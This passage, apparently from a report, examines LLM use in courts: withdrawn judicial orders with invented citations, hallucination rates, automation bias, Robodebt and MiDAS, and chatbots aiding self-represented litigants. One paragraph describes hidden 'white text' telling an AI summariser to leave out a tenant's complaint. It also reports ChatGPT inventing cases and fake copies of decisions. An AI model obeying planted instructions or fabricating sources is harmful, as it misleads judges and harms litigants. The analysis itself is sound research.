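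The numbers do not carry over to LLMs, because an AUC of 0.70 describes a formula that uses a few recorded facts, while an LLM can read the police report, the medical letter and the defendant's own statement. This gives the software much of U, but also some of the noise, such as an officer's hostile tone. Researchers would have to measure again whether the extra information helps more than it misleads.

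The finding that judges often disregard risk scores does not show that they will resist LLMs. A risk score is a number with no argument attached, while an LLM can produce a fluent argument with citations, which may make automation bias stronger. The next section discusses this risk.

The largest obstacle to repeating the Dane County trial with LLMs is that no later event, like a missed court date, shows whether a judge decided a disputed eviction or asylum claim correctly. Researchers could have several experienced judges decide the same file independently, without seeing the software's answer, and compare assisted decisions with theirs. Where those judges disagreed, researchers could still check the assisted decisions for plain errors, such as a wrong date or reliance on an overruled case.

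## How do machine errors get past the person in charge?

Errors that a court should easily catch, such as a wrong date or a misdescribed case, can get through when a draft skips its usual review. This happened in the offices of two US federal judges, who in July 2025 withdrew orders containing basic factual errors and later acknowledged that their staff had used an LLM. Errors can also survive a review if the reviewer trusts the machine too much or nothing on the page looks wrong.

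### How a false citation entered a court order

Shareholders of CorMedix, a drug company, sued it for allegedly misleading them about the approval of its main product. The company asked Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey to dismiss the suit. One issue was whether the shareholders had alleged enough to suggest scienter, meaning that executives knew their statements were false or were reckless about whether they were true. On June 30, 2025, the court published an opinion that let the suit continue.

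The opinion relied partly on *Stichting Pensioenfonds Metaal en Techniek v. Verizon*, which it described as a 2021 decision by a federal court in New York that had found that access to internal emails and memos supported scienter. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, CorMedix's lawyers could match the name only to a 2025 decision from New Jersey, which had dismissed the claim and did not discuss internal emails or memos. The lawyers also found that the opinion misstated the outcomes of two other cases, included several quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions, and wrongly attributed two quotations to the defendants.

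Neals (2025) explained what had happened in an October letter to the director of the federal courts' Administrative Office, answering questions from Senator Chuck Grassley. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research on the case without permission and without telling anyone, breaking the rules of both the judge's office and the law school. Drafts in that office normally go through several levels of review, in which specialized software checks the citations and clerks verify the results. The court published an early draft that had skipped this review. Neals does not say which errors came from ChatGPT, so the *Stichting* citation probably did, but this is not proven.

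The opinion stood for more than three weeks. In that time, lawyers in a separate securities suit cited it to another judge to support their argument, and they didn't offer to withdraw the citation until their opponents pointed out some of the errors. If ChatGPT was the source, its false account of a case passed from an intern's research into a draft, then into a court order, and then into a second lawsuit.

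Neals (2025) again refused to dismiss the suit in a replacement opinion issued in August. The errors therefore may not have changed the result, although a judge who has already announced one outcome may find it harder to reach a different one.

Neals attributes the episode to human error, which is a fair explanation of the publication. But his office had already banned generative AI for research and drafting, and the ban did not prevent the error. It may have made the error harder to spot, because colleagues who believed nobody was using an LLM had little reason to look for invented quotations.

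### The second order

The other order came from Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi. It was a temporary restraining order, which binds the parties at once while the court considers the case. Wingate (2025) reports that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft from information in the public court file. The two accounts are otherwise very similar:

| | Neals | Wingate |
|---|---|---|
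| Order published | June 30, 2025 | July 20, 2025 |
| Who used AI | Law school intern | Law clerk |
| Tool and task | ChatGPT, for legal research | Perplexity, for drafting |
| Missing check | Standard review, including citations | Standard review, including citations |
| Who reported the errors | Defendants' lawyers | Defendants' lawyers |
| Changes afterward | Written ban on generative AI, stricter review | Review by a second clerk, cited cases printed and attached |

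Between them, the two orders misquoted state law, referred to people who did not appear in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

Both judges describe the published text as an early draft that should never have reached the public record. Neither says who put it there or whether he had read it first. The remedy depends on whether he had. The office needs a better publication procedure if the judge never saw the draft, but if he read it and missed the errors, a second reader might miss them too.

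Wingate's new rule that staff print every cited case is a good one because it exposes cases that do not exist. It catches a misdescribed ruling only if someone reads the printout, since a clerk could have printed and attached the real *Stichting* decision and still missed that it went the other way.

In both cases the losing side had lawyers with the time and knowledge to check the order. The tenant in the eviction example has neither. If a judge's order cited an invented case against her, she would probably assume the case was real.

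### How common are false citations?

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, maintains the main database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), up from 1,455 in May. A separate UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

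*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that a judge silently ignored. Most of the cases involve self-represented litigants, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

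The number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had 117 for the fourth quarter by November 23, a pace of about 200 for the whole quarter. Some recent decisions have probably not reached him yet, so the latest drop may be smaller than it looks. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, and he does not consider the total very large.

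A test of earlier models gives less reason for optimism. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. The decline in court cases came later, so newer models may have reversed that rise. Lawyers may also have become more careful, though some have not. Scientific American reported that in April 2026 Alabama's highest court sanctioned a lawyer who had promised to stop citing invented cases and then cited more "at the end of the very next sentence".

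The kinds of errors may also be changing. According to Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the errors are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. These are harder for courts to spot than a nonexistent case, so a falling error count could partly mean that errors have become harder to detect.

### Does retrieval solve the problem?

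Retrieval should reduce invented cases because the LLM answers from real documents. An early test by Magesh and colleagues, published in a journal in 2025, found that commercial legal research tools with retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries (cited in *Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). Those rates, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) also cites, describe products from 2024 and are a poor guide to what the same companies sell now.

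*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) is a more recent test that covers research systems instead of commercial products. It combines two search methods with four LLMs and tests the eight systems on 317 questions about EU data protection law and a national civil code. The paper splits each answer into separate claims and counts a claim as a hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or does not support it, so some of the hallucinations could be true statements that lack a source.

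The best system combined GPT-5 with a keyword search. Only 1.5% of its claims about data protection law were hallucinations, but 20% of its answers contained at least one, because an average answer made about 18 claims. On the civil code, 8% of its answers contained one. The worst system, which used a small Llama model, hallucinated in 48% of its answers about data protection law. Replacing GPT-5's keyword search with one based on meaning raised the share of its data protection answers with a hallucination from 20% to 36%.

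The exact rates deserve some caution because two of them are inconsistent. The study also reports a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims, so it should never exceed the broader one. Yet for the best system's answers on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the broad rate is 8.3%. The study is better evidence that hallucinations persist with retrieval and vary greatly between systems than it is for any single figure.

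A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis often cite cases that do not support the stated point. A tool asked whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity might answer that the state's courts are split and cite a real case that does not show a split. *Commit or Abstain?* mentions that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements of law from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

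### Errors that a citation check misses

Checking that a case exists is only the first step. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes the stricter test of whether the source supports the particular claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. *Stichting* would turn up in a search by name but fail almost every part of this test.

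Other mistakes involve no false statement. Harvey, a company that sells legal AI, tested briefs written by LLMs. According to Hicks's summary of the results, even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. In the eviction case, a brief for the tenant might discuss the broken heating at length, with correct law and accurate citations, but concede that the landlord gave proper notice. Only someone who knew the file would notice that the brief had given up an argument that should have won the case.

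Omissions from summaries are also hard to catch, because finding them means reading the original, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucinations as inherent to the technology and tries to direct reviewers to omissions and unsupported claims in summaries of sworn testimony. This could make review much faster if the software that looks for omissions does not miss the same facts that the summary left out.

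Someone could also cause an error on purpose. According to UK Human Rights Blog, the guidance for English judges warns of "white text", which a computer can read but a person cannot see. A landlord's statement could include an invisible instruction to leave the heating complaint out of any summary. A judge who compared the summary with the visible statement would find nothing wrong with the statement and could not tell why the summary favored the landlord.

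### Different answers to the same question

A reviewer who sees one answer cannot tell whether the model would give the same answer again. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme tested this in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025). They gave leading models 500 hard questions from real cases, each with the facts and both parties' arguments, and asked repeatedly which party should win. The same model sometimes chose different winners for an identical question, even at the setting that makes its output most predictable.

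Suppose a model favors the landlord in seven of ten runs of the same case. A judge who asks once has a 30% chance of getting an answer for the tenant, and that answer may sound just as confident as one for the landlord. Two judges who each ask once about identical cases have a 42% chance of getting opposite advice (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

These models date from 2024, and models are not always unstable. GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs of the car accident case described earlier. That case had a clear answer under the study's design, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose hard questions, on which human judges also disagree. The practical problem is that the user doesn't see how the model's answers vary. A court could cheaply reduce this problem by running the same question several times and showing the judge how the answers divide. But a model that gives the same answer every time could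 still be wrong.

Irrelevant facts can also influence a model. Sierra Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested five models from 2025 with pairs of short stories that differed in one detail. In one pair, a classmate borrows a student's iPad and either returns it or breaks it. The student behaves the same way in both versions, so ratings of her moral character should not differ. But all five models rated her 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when she was a victim. People in an earlier experiment raised their ratings by about half a point. A model with this tendency might make a victim's testimony seem more credible than it should.

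In another pair, workers sued their employer for discrimination. The models awarded about 1.6 to 3.1 times as much when the company was prestigious, compared with about three times in research on human decisions. This is weaker evidence of bias, since a court may legitimately punish a richer company more heavily. The variation between runs is more troubling, with awards from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranging from $20 million to $325 million.

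A high school student conducted the study alone, with only ten valid runs per model for each story. It tested the models without a human reviewer, so it does not show whether a judge would correct them. A judge who received only the $325 million figure would have some reason to doubt it, but one who received a summary that described the victim a little too warmly would have much less.

### What does checking cost?

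Suppose a legal memo takes 120 minutes to research and write by hand. An LLM drafts it in 20 minutes, but the draft has 15 citations, and opening each source to confirm that it supports the claim takes four minutes. Checking them all takes 60 minutes, so the whole job takes 80 minutes, 40 fewer than by hand.

Skipping the check would save another hour. But if each of the 15 citations independently has a 3% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.97^15, or about 37%. The next table repeats this calculation with the rates that Liu and colleagues measured. Its last column shows how long a reviewer would work, on average, for each false citation found.

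| Share of citations that are false | Chance of at least one in 15 | Checking time per false citation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (early GPT-3.5) | 99% | 16 minutes |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 64% | 1 hour 1 minute |
| 3% (example) | 37% | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1.23% (best GPT-4o) | 17% | 5 hours 25 minutes |

False citations may cluster in certain memos, such as those on obscure subjects, which would lower the chance that a given memo has one. But Liu and colleagues counted only cases that do not exist or whose name and reference do not match. Also counting real cases that do not support the claim they are cited for would raise the rates.

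The last column helps explain why people stop checking. A reviewer checking a bad model's work finds a false citation every quarter of an hour. With a good model, the reviewer could work for most of a day and find none, even though one memo in six would still contain a false citation if nobody checked.

The saving of 40 minutes also disappears if each check takes six minutes and 40 seconds instead of four, or if the memo has 25 citations instead of 15. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document than GPT-3.5 did, and that the cases are less famous, which makes them harder to verify. The memo may be more thorough as a result, but the lawyer has more to check.

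When a lawyer skips a check, much of the resulting work falls on other people. She saves an hour, while her opponent, a law clerk and perhaps a judge each spend time searching for a case that does not exist. Professional duties to verify, which a later section covers, are partly meant to move that work back to the person who used the tool.

Software can do some of the checking. CourtListener, a free database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, lets anyone look up whether a cited case exists, but it does not show whether the case supports the claim. Liu and colleagues gave LLMs access to legal databases and tested them on 1,300 excerpts, some with planted errors. GPT-5 caught 84% of the false citations overall and 83% of those that misrepresented a case's content, but only 53% of wrong page references. If it caught 84% of the errors in the example, the chance that the memo still had a false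 citation would fall from 37% to about 7%. But its overall score implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms, which a person would have to investigate.

The same system found several citation errors in real briefs written before LLMs existed. Lawyers make such mistakes too, so a fair comparison measures AI against ordinary legal work rather than perfection.

A check also has to be independent of the tool that made the error. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that first made hallucinations notorious, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too.

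### Why do people trust a wrong answer?

Even when an official reviews the software's output, automation bias can lead them to trust it too readily. Cofone distinguishes this from algorithmic bias, which is a fault in the software. The two can combine, so that the software underrates one group's claims and the official who should notice assumes the ratings are justified.

Cofone argues that a person working with a machine needs to trust it the right amount, and that decision-makers often defer too much. The right amount is hard to learn on the job. A clerk who has verified 80 citations without finding an error has good evidence that the tool is reliable, and she can reasonably trust it more than she did on the first day. But her job is to find the rare citation that is wrong, and knowing that the tool is usually right doesn't help her identify it.

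According to the judges, the two withdrawn orders were never reviewed before they were issued, so automation bias does not fully explain how the errors got through. The intern and the clerk may have trusted the tools too much, but the judges did not say in their letters what either of them checked.

There is also good evidence that judges do not simply do what a computer suggests. As the previous section described, judges in Dane County and Virginia often departed from the recommendations of risk tools.

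Judges may respond differently to LLM text than to a risk score because rejecting the text takes more work. A judge who rejects a score can set bail as she would have done anyway, but if she rejects a draft opinion she has to write another one, so accepting the draft is easier even if she has doubts about it. The draft also gives reasons, and a reader who finds a plausible reason may stop looking for a better one.

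Readers may also mistake good prose for careful work. Before LLMs, a polished brief with accurate citations usually meant that a lawyer had spent time on the case. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes a growing number of filings that cite real cases in a confident tone, although no lawyer seems to have engaged with the facts or the research. A judge who still treats polish as a sign of effort will give these filings too much credit.

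This argument is an inference from how scores and drafts differ, and the opposite effect is possible, because written reasons can reveal a mistake that a bare number would not. If the draft states that the landlord waited 14 days, the judge can compare the dates and see that the landlord waited 11. A trial could test this by giving judges the same recommendations, some of them wrong, as either a single line or a full draft, and comparing how many errors they catch.

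### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies therefore offer a safeguard that does not work, which, he argues, makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools and shifts the blame for mistakes to the officials who use them.

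Suppose a housing authority wants to buy software that recommends evictions and is wrong in one case in ten. The public would probably object if the software decided alone, so the authority could add an official who approves each recommendation. That would remove the political obstacle, but if the official caught only one error in ten, the error rate of the final decisions would fall only from 10% to 9%.

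Green wants governments to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that people can oversee it as planned. He does not conclude that they should remove the official. The evidence from risk scores partly supports him, because judges often overrode the tool but most did not override it well. Frequent overrides show that judges have kept their independence, but not that they catch the tool's errors.

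His argument is strongest where the reviewer has little time or information, and weaker for errors that a reader can catch by checking a source. A clerk with the printed *Stichting* decision in front of her could have seen that the court dismissed the claim. Human review of citations is a realistic safeguard if an office pays for the hours.

### When governments removed the check

Two benefit systems show what can happen with little or no human checking. Both applied fairly simple rules to large numbers of people, without using an LLM.

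Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had received too much welfare. Entitlement depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax office's data often covered a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across the periods and compared the result with what people had reported.

Suppose a woman earned $2,000 every two weeks for the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging her yearly income of $26,000 over 26 two-week periods gives $1,000 per period, so she would appear to have hidden $1,000 in every period in which she earned nothing.

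Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for records. Robodebt largely removed that step and left recipients to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

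The missing check was only part of the cause. The Royal Commission found that in 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had questioned whether averaging was legal, and the government went ahead. An official told to apply the same rule by hand would have produced the same false debt. Human review would have helped only if officials had been free to reject the rule or look for the real figures.

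Michigan began using a system called MiDAS in October 2013 to search for fraud in unemployment benefits. When its records conflicted, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no answer arrived in time, it could automatically rule that the claimant had committed fraud. Many claimants never saw the questions because the system posted them to online accounts they no longer used. The penalty could be four times the amount in dispute, plus interest.

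The state's unemployment agency later reviewed its fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015. It reversed 85% of the roughly 40,000 findings that the software had made alone. Even when a person had taken some part, it reversed 44% of about 22,600 findings. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap between the two rates does not measure exactly how much human involvement helped.

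## Do chatbots help people who have no lawyer?

Chatbots help people without lawyers write legal documents, and they have probably led more people to file lawsuits. There is little sign that these people win more often, and nobody has measured whether they end up better off.

### Four kinds of help

A chatbot might help someone understand a legal problem, file a claim or a defense, win the case, or be better off in the end. In the eviction example, the tenant might learn that her landlord had to give 14 days' notice. She might then file an answer that raises the point, and the judge might dismiss the case because of it. She would be better off if she kept an apartment with working heat without spending more time and money on the dispute than that apartment was worth to her.

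Success at one stage does not guarantee success at the next. A landlord who loses because he sued too early can give proper notice and sue again. A tenant could also benefit without filing anything, for instance if a well-written letter persuaded the landlord to fix the heating.

Whether a chatbot helps someone depends on what they would have done without it. A good lawyer would probably serve them better, but if they cannot get one, the fair comparison is with a search engine, a friend or no help at all.

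### What people ask chatbots

About one in six people with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot for help with it, according to the British charity JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 had asked a chatbot for help, information or advice.

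Seventy-seven of them shared their conversations. Many wanted help understanding or writing something. One participant pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language". Another had been contacted by a bailiff about council tax and wanted a script for the phone call.

Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. On average they drew on 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but fewer of them had consulted a solicitor (34% against 45%). Some may have chosen a chatbot over a solicitor, while others may have been unable to afford a solicitor anyway. The survey measured chatbot use rather than the quality of the answers, which JUSTICE leaves to later research. Its participants came from an online panel, so it excluded people who are not online.

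### More people are suing without a lawyer

The best evidence on filing comes from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) analyzed records of more than 4.5 million civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. The share of cases with a self-represented party stayed around 11% until 2023, then rose to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of these cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025.

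*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) reports a similar rise across about 2.8 million filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9% after it. The two studies use much of the same court data, so neither independently confirms the other.

Almost all of the increase came from people who sued. Cases with only a self-represented plaintiff roughly doubled, from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The tenant in the eviction example would not appear in these figures, because she is a defendant and her case would normally be in a state court. State and local courts handle more than 90% of American civil cases, so these studies miss most people who go to court without a lawyer.

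The rise was steepest where writing a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, is a large part of the work. Cohen-Sasson found that the self-represented share rose from 28% to 36% in civil rights cases but hardly changed in intellectual property cases, which require more technical expertise.

The additional cases also brought more paperwork. A docket entry records an event in a case, such as a motion, a response or a judge's order. Shah and Levy counted the entries that self-represented cases generated in their first 180 days, using the 54 of 94 district courts with complete records. By mid-2025, the total per court was 158% above its average before ChatGPT. Entries per case rose by 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the increase came from the larger number of cases. Entries also rose in cases with lawyers on both sides, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case.

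### How much of the writing is AI?

Shah and Levy also checked the complaints for AI-generated text. They drew 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged only one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, before ChatGPT was in general use, so false positives were very rare. It flagged 1% of complaints from 2023, 3.5% from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026.

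The 18% figure comes from 36 of 200 complaints, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%. A more serious limitation is that the sample includes complaints written by lawyers, and probably too many of them, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply much of the public archive that Shah and Levy used. The figure therefore shows that AI writing has spread in federal complaints generally, but not how many self-represented people used it.

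Cohen-Sasson examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory". The study scored each complaint on three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, certain favored words and a varied vocabulary. Among complaints that people wrote freely, the share scoring above the study's threshold was 13.9 percentage points higher after ChatGPT's release than before. Among complaints on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose, the increase was 4.3 points.

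Some complaints filed before ChatGPT was released also scored above the threshold, so a high score does not prove that a particular person used AI. The method also misses anyone who asked a chatbot for advice and then wrote the complaint in their own words.

### Did AI cause the rise?

Shah and Levy call their study descriptive. Everyone with an internet connection got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no comparison group without it. Their argument that AI caused the rise is based on two facts: the self-represented share had been stable for two decades, and the change was widespread. In all but six states, self-represented filings in 2025 exceeded the highest annual count from 2005 to 2022, so a local policy cannot explain the rise.

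Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that this evidence does not show that AI is driving the increase. Among other objections, it points out that the published test Shah and Levy cite for Pangram, the AI detector, did not include legal text, and that AI detectors have a history of flagging work by non-native English speakers as AI-generated.

Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older documents, all of them legal complaints, which largely answers the concern about legal text. The concern about non-native speakers remains, because they may be rare in a sample dominated by lawyers. The response also notes that detectors often miss AI text that someone has paraphrased, but such misses would make the true share higher than 18%. The rise in lawsuits appears in court records and does not depend on the detector. The response obscures this by putting the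 1,600 complaints at the center of the study and describing them all as the work of self-represented people.

Georgetown Law also points to economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. Such lawsuits would add to the number of self-represented defendants, but that number fell in federal court. Hardship could still have led more people to sue, for example over a foreclosure or an error in a credit report.

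Fee waivers offer another way to test whether poverty explains the rise in self-represented plaintiffs, because courts grant them to people who cannot afford the $405 filing fee. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of these plaintiffs with a waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Because their total number rose by 55%, the number with a waiver still grew by about 31%, but roughly three-quarters of the additional plaintiffs had no waiver. Poverty alone is therefore unlikely to explain the rise, although many people in financial trouble can still pay $405.

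Past recessions provide mixed evidence. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's own data as showing that self-represented filings rose 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* cites official figures showing that they rose nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Either figure would mean that filings can rise without AI. But in Cohen-Sasson's data, the self-represented share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year from 2008 to 2022, compared with about 3 points a year after ChatGPT's release.

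The response is partly right that the trend began earlier. In the last four quarters before ChatGPT's release, self-represented plaintiffs brought 13.1% of cases, above the long-run average of 11.3%.

Politics may explain some of the jump in 2025. By October of that year, the federal consumer protection bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. People these agencies might have helped may have sued on their own. But in Shah and Levy's figures, more than half of the increase in the self-represented share had happened by September 2024, before the new administration took office.

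AI is therefore probably one cause of the rise, but nobody knows how much of the rise it accounts for. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that no study has yet shown whether AI is leading people to file lawsuits they would not otherwise have filed.

### Why has more filing not brought more success?

Shah and Levy found little change in how cases ended for people who represented themselves. Among cases resolved within 180 days, dismissals by a judge rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%. Losses fell from 19% to 13%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

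Georgetown Law says the lower share of losses and higher share of settlements may be an improvement, but does not mention that dismissals rose. Dismissals and losses together fell from about 79% to 76%, so there may have been a small improvement. The counts changed much more than the shares. Settlements rose from about 390 to more than 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about two and a half additional dismissals for each additional settlement.

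The court data don't show whether that is a good trade, because they don't include what the settlements were worth or what the dismissed cases cost the people who brought them. A settlement might bring a plaintiff $20,000 or just an agreement to drop the matter.

Cohen-Sasson compared freely written complaints that showed signs of AI with those that did not:

| | Signs of AI | No signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
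| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiff had a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Case dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended at an early stage, before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The plaintiffs whose complaints showed signs of AI were more often new to the sample, so habitual litigants do not explain the pattern. Their complaints contained more citations, but courts dismissed those complaints more often. The two groups won 3 of 47 cases and 28 of 333, a difference that means very little because one more win in the smaller group would have closed it. The difference in fee waivers could also be due to chance.

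Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the higher dismissal rate. A federal complaint has to state facts that make the claim plausible, and citations cannot replace them. A chatbot could write a discrimination complaint that cites ten cases but never says what the manager did, because the user never mentioned it. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker cases, since the effort of writing a complaint used to discourage people with doubtful claims. LLMs also tend to agree with their users, which may make a weak claim seem stronger than it is. The study cannot separate these explanations.

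Part of the gap may come from how the complaints were compared. The comparison covers only cases that have ended, and the complaints with signs of AI are more recent on average. A recent case that has already ended must have ended quickly, often through an early dismissal. The group with signs of AI also leaves out people who used a chatbot carefully and rewrote its text. The results therefore do not show that using AI made anyone's complaint worse.

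If more people sued and the success rate stayed the same, more plaintiffs would win. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard has value even for people who lose. This is a fair point, though it is weaker for someone whose case ends before the other side has answered.

Accounts of individual cases differ. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations but could not find one to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He told Law360 Pulse that AI had been "a game changer" in drafting the complaints, and he has partially defeated a motion to dismiss one of them. A defense lawyer described a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and threw out her case, although he believes a lawyer could have recovered something for her. Both accounts could be right, because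 Zhong's alternative was not suing at all, while the defense lawyer was comparing AI with a lawyer.

### Are these litigants a burden?

Georgetown Law objects that Shah and Levy blame self-represented people for straining the courts, even though AI is the only resource those people can afford. The objection has merit because courts exist to hear people's claims, and a rise in claims may mean that more people can use their rights.

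Represented parties have also added to the workload. Shah and Levy describe the number of filings by represented parties as flat, but their totals imply that it was about 7% above the long-run average in 2025. Cohen-Sasson, who counts only original filings and uses different years, finds a fall of about 3%. Lawyers on both sides now generate more docket entries per case.

Courts have extra work to do, whoever causes it. Congress fixes the number of federal judges, so how they spend their time matters to everyone waiting for a decision, including other people without lawyers. So far, though, self-represented cases take no longer to resolve than before the pandemic. The 158% rise in docket entries overstates the extra work if many entries are brief scheduling notices. The data measure how much activity has increased, but not whether a failed claim wasted the court's time.

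More work for the courts can be a sign of progress. Georgetown Law notes that debt collectors file lawsuits in bulk and often win by default because the defendant never responds. If a chatbot helped some of those defendants respond, the courts would have more to do, but fewer people would lose without a hearing.

### Why can a chatbot pass a law exam and still give poor advice?

LLMs have done well on legal benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that these scores show the best a model can do, because a legal expert has already selected the relevant facts for each question, put them in order and explained what stage the case has reached. People without lawyers have to do this themselves.

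A test question about the eviction case would include the dates of the landlord's notice (March 3) and lawsuit (March 14). The tenant might write only that her landlord is throwing her out and the heating has been broken for months. She leaves out the dates because she does not know they matter, and legal reasoning cannot recover them from her message.

Lou and Shin tested three small OpenAI models on 100 multiple-choice law questions, adding either typing errors or irrelevant sentences about scenery. Accuracy generally fell, and the ranking of the models changed. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the models were small and old, and the test added a typing error every two to four words, which is more than most people make. Facts missing from users' questions are likely to be a bigger problem.

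*LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many key facts people leave out when they ask for legal advice. Eight law students and eight other students read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote their requests from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the key facts and the others 68.1%. The groups were small, but the difference fits the idea that legal training teaches people which facts matter.

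The researchers then gave incomplete requests to three advanced LLMs. In only 4% to 7% of responses, the models told the user that important facts were missing. In 34% to 41%, they simply predicted how the court would rule.

A larger test covered 432 cases and ten models, with another LLM playing a cooperative user who knew the facts. The models had to predict whether the court had granted each claim in full, in part or not at all. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the court and 0 is no better than chance, Claude Opus 5 did best:

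| What Claude Opus 5 had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete request | 0.43 |
| Incomplete request, with a chance to ask questions | 0.52 |
| Complete request | 0.65 |

Asking questions recovered about 40% of the score lost to missing facts. In a separate test, questions that failed to bring out the important facts lowered the score to 0.39, slightly worse than asking nothing. A chatbot therefore has to ask the right questions, which is much of what a lawyer does in a first meeting. A real tenant may also be less cooperative than a simulated one, or may not have the dates at hand.

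Lawyers have noticed that chatbots the public uses sometimes fail to ask about important facts. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four attorneys each reviewed ten conversations about immigration, foreclosure or personal injury. Some chatbots did not ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only the injuries they think are most serious. Several recommended bankruptcy or similar steps to stop a foreclosure sale. The reviewing attorney thought an adviser should first find out whether the homeowner could afford to keep the house or would do better to sell it.

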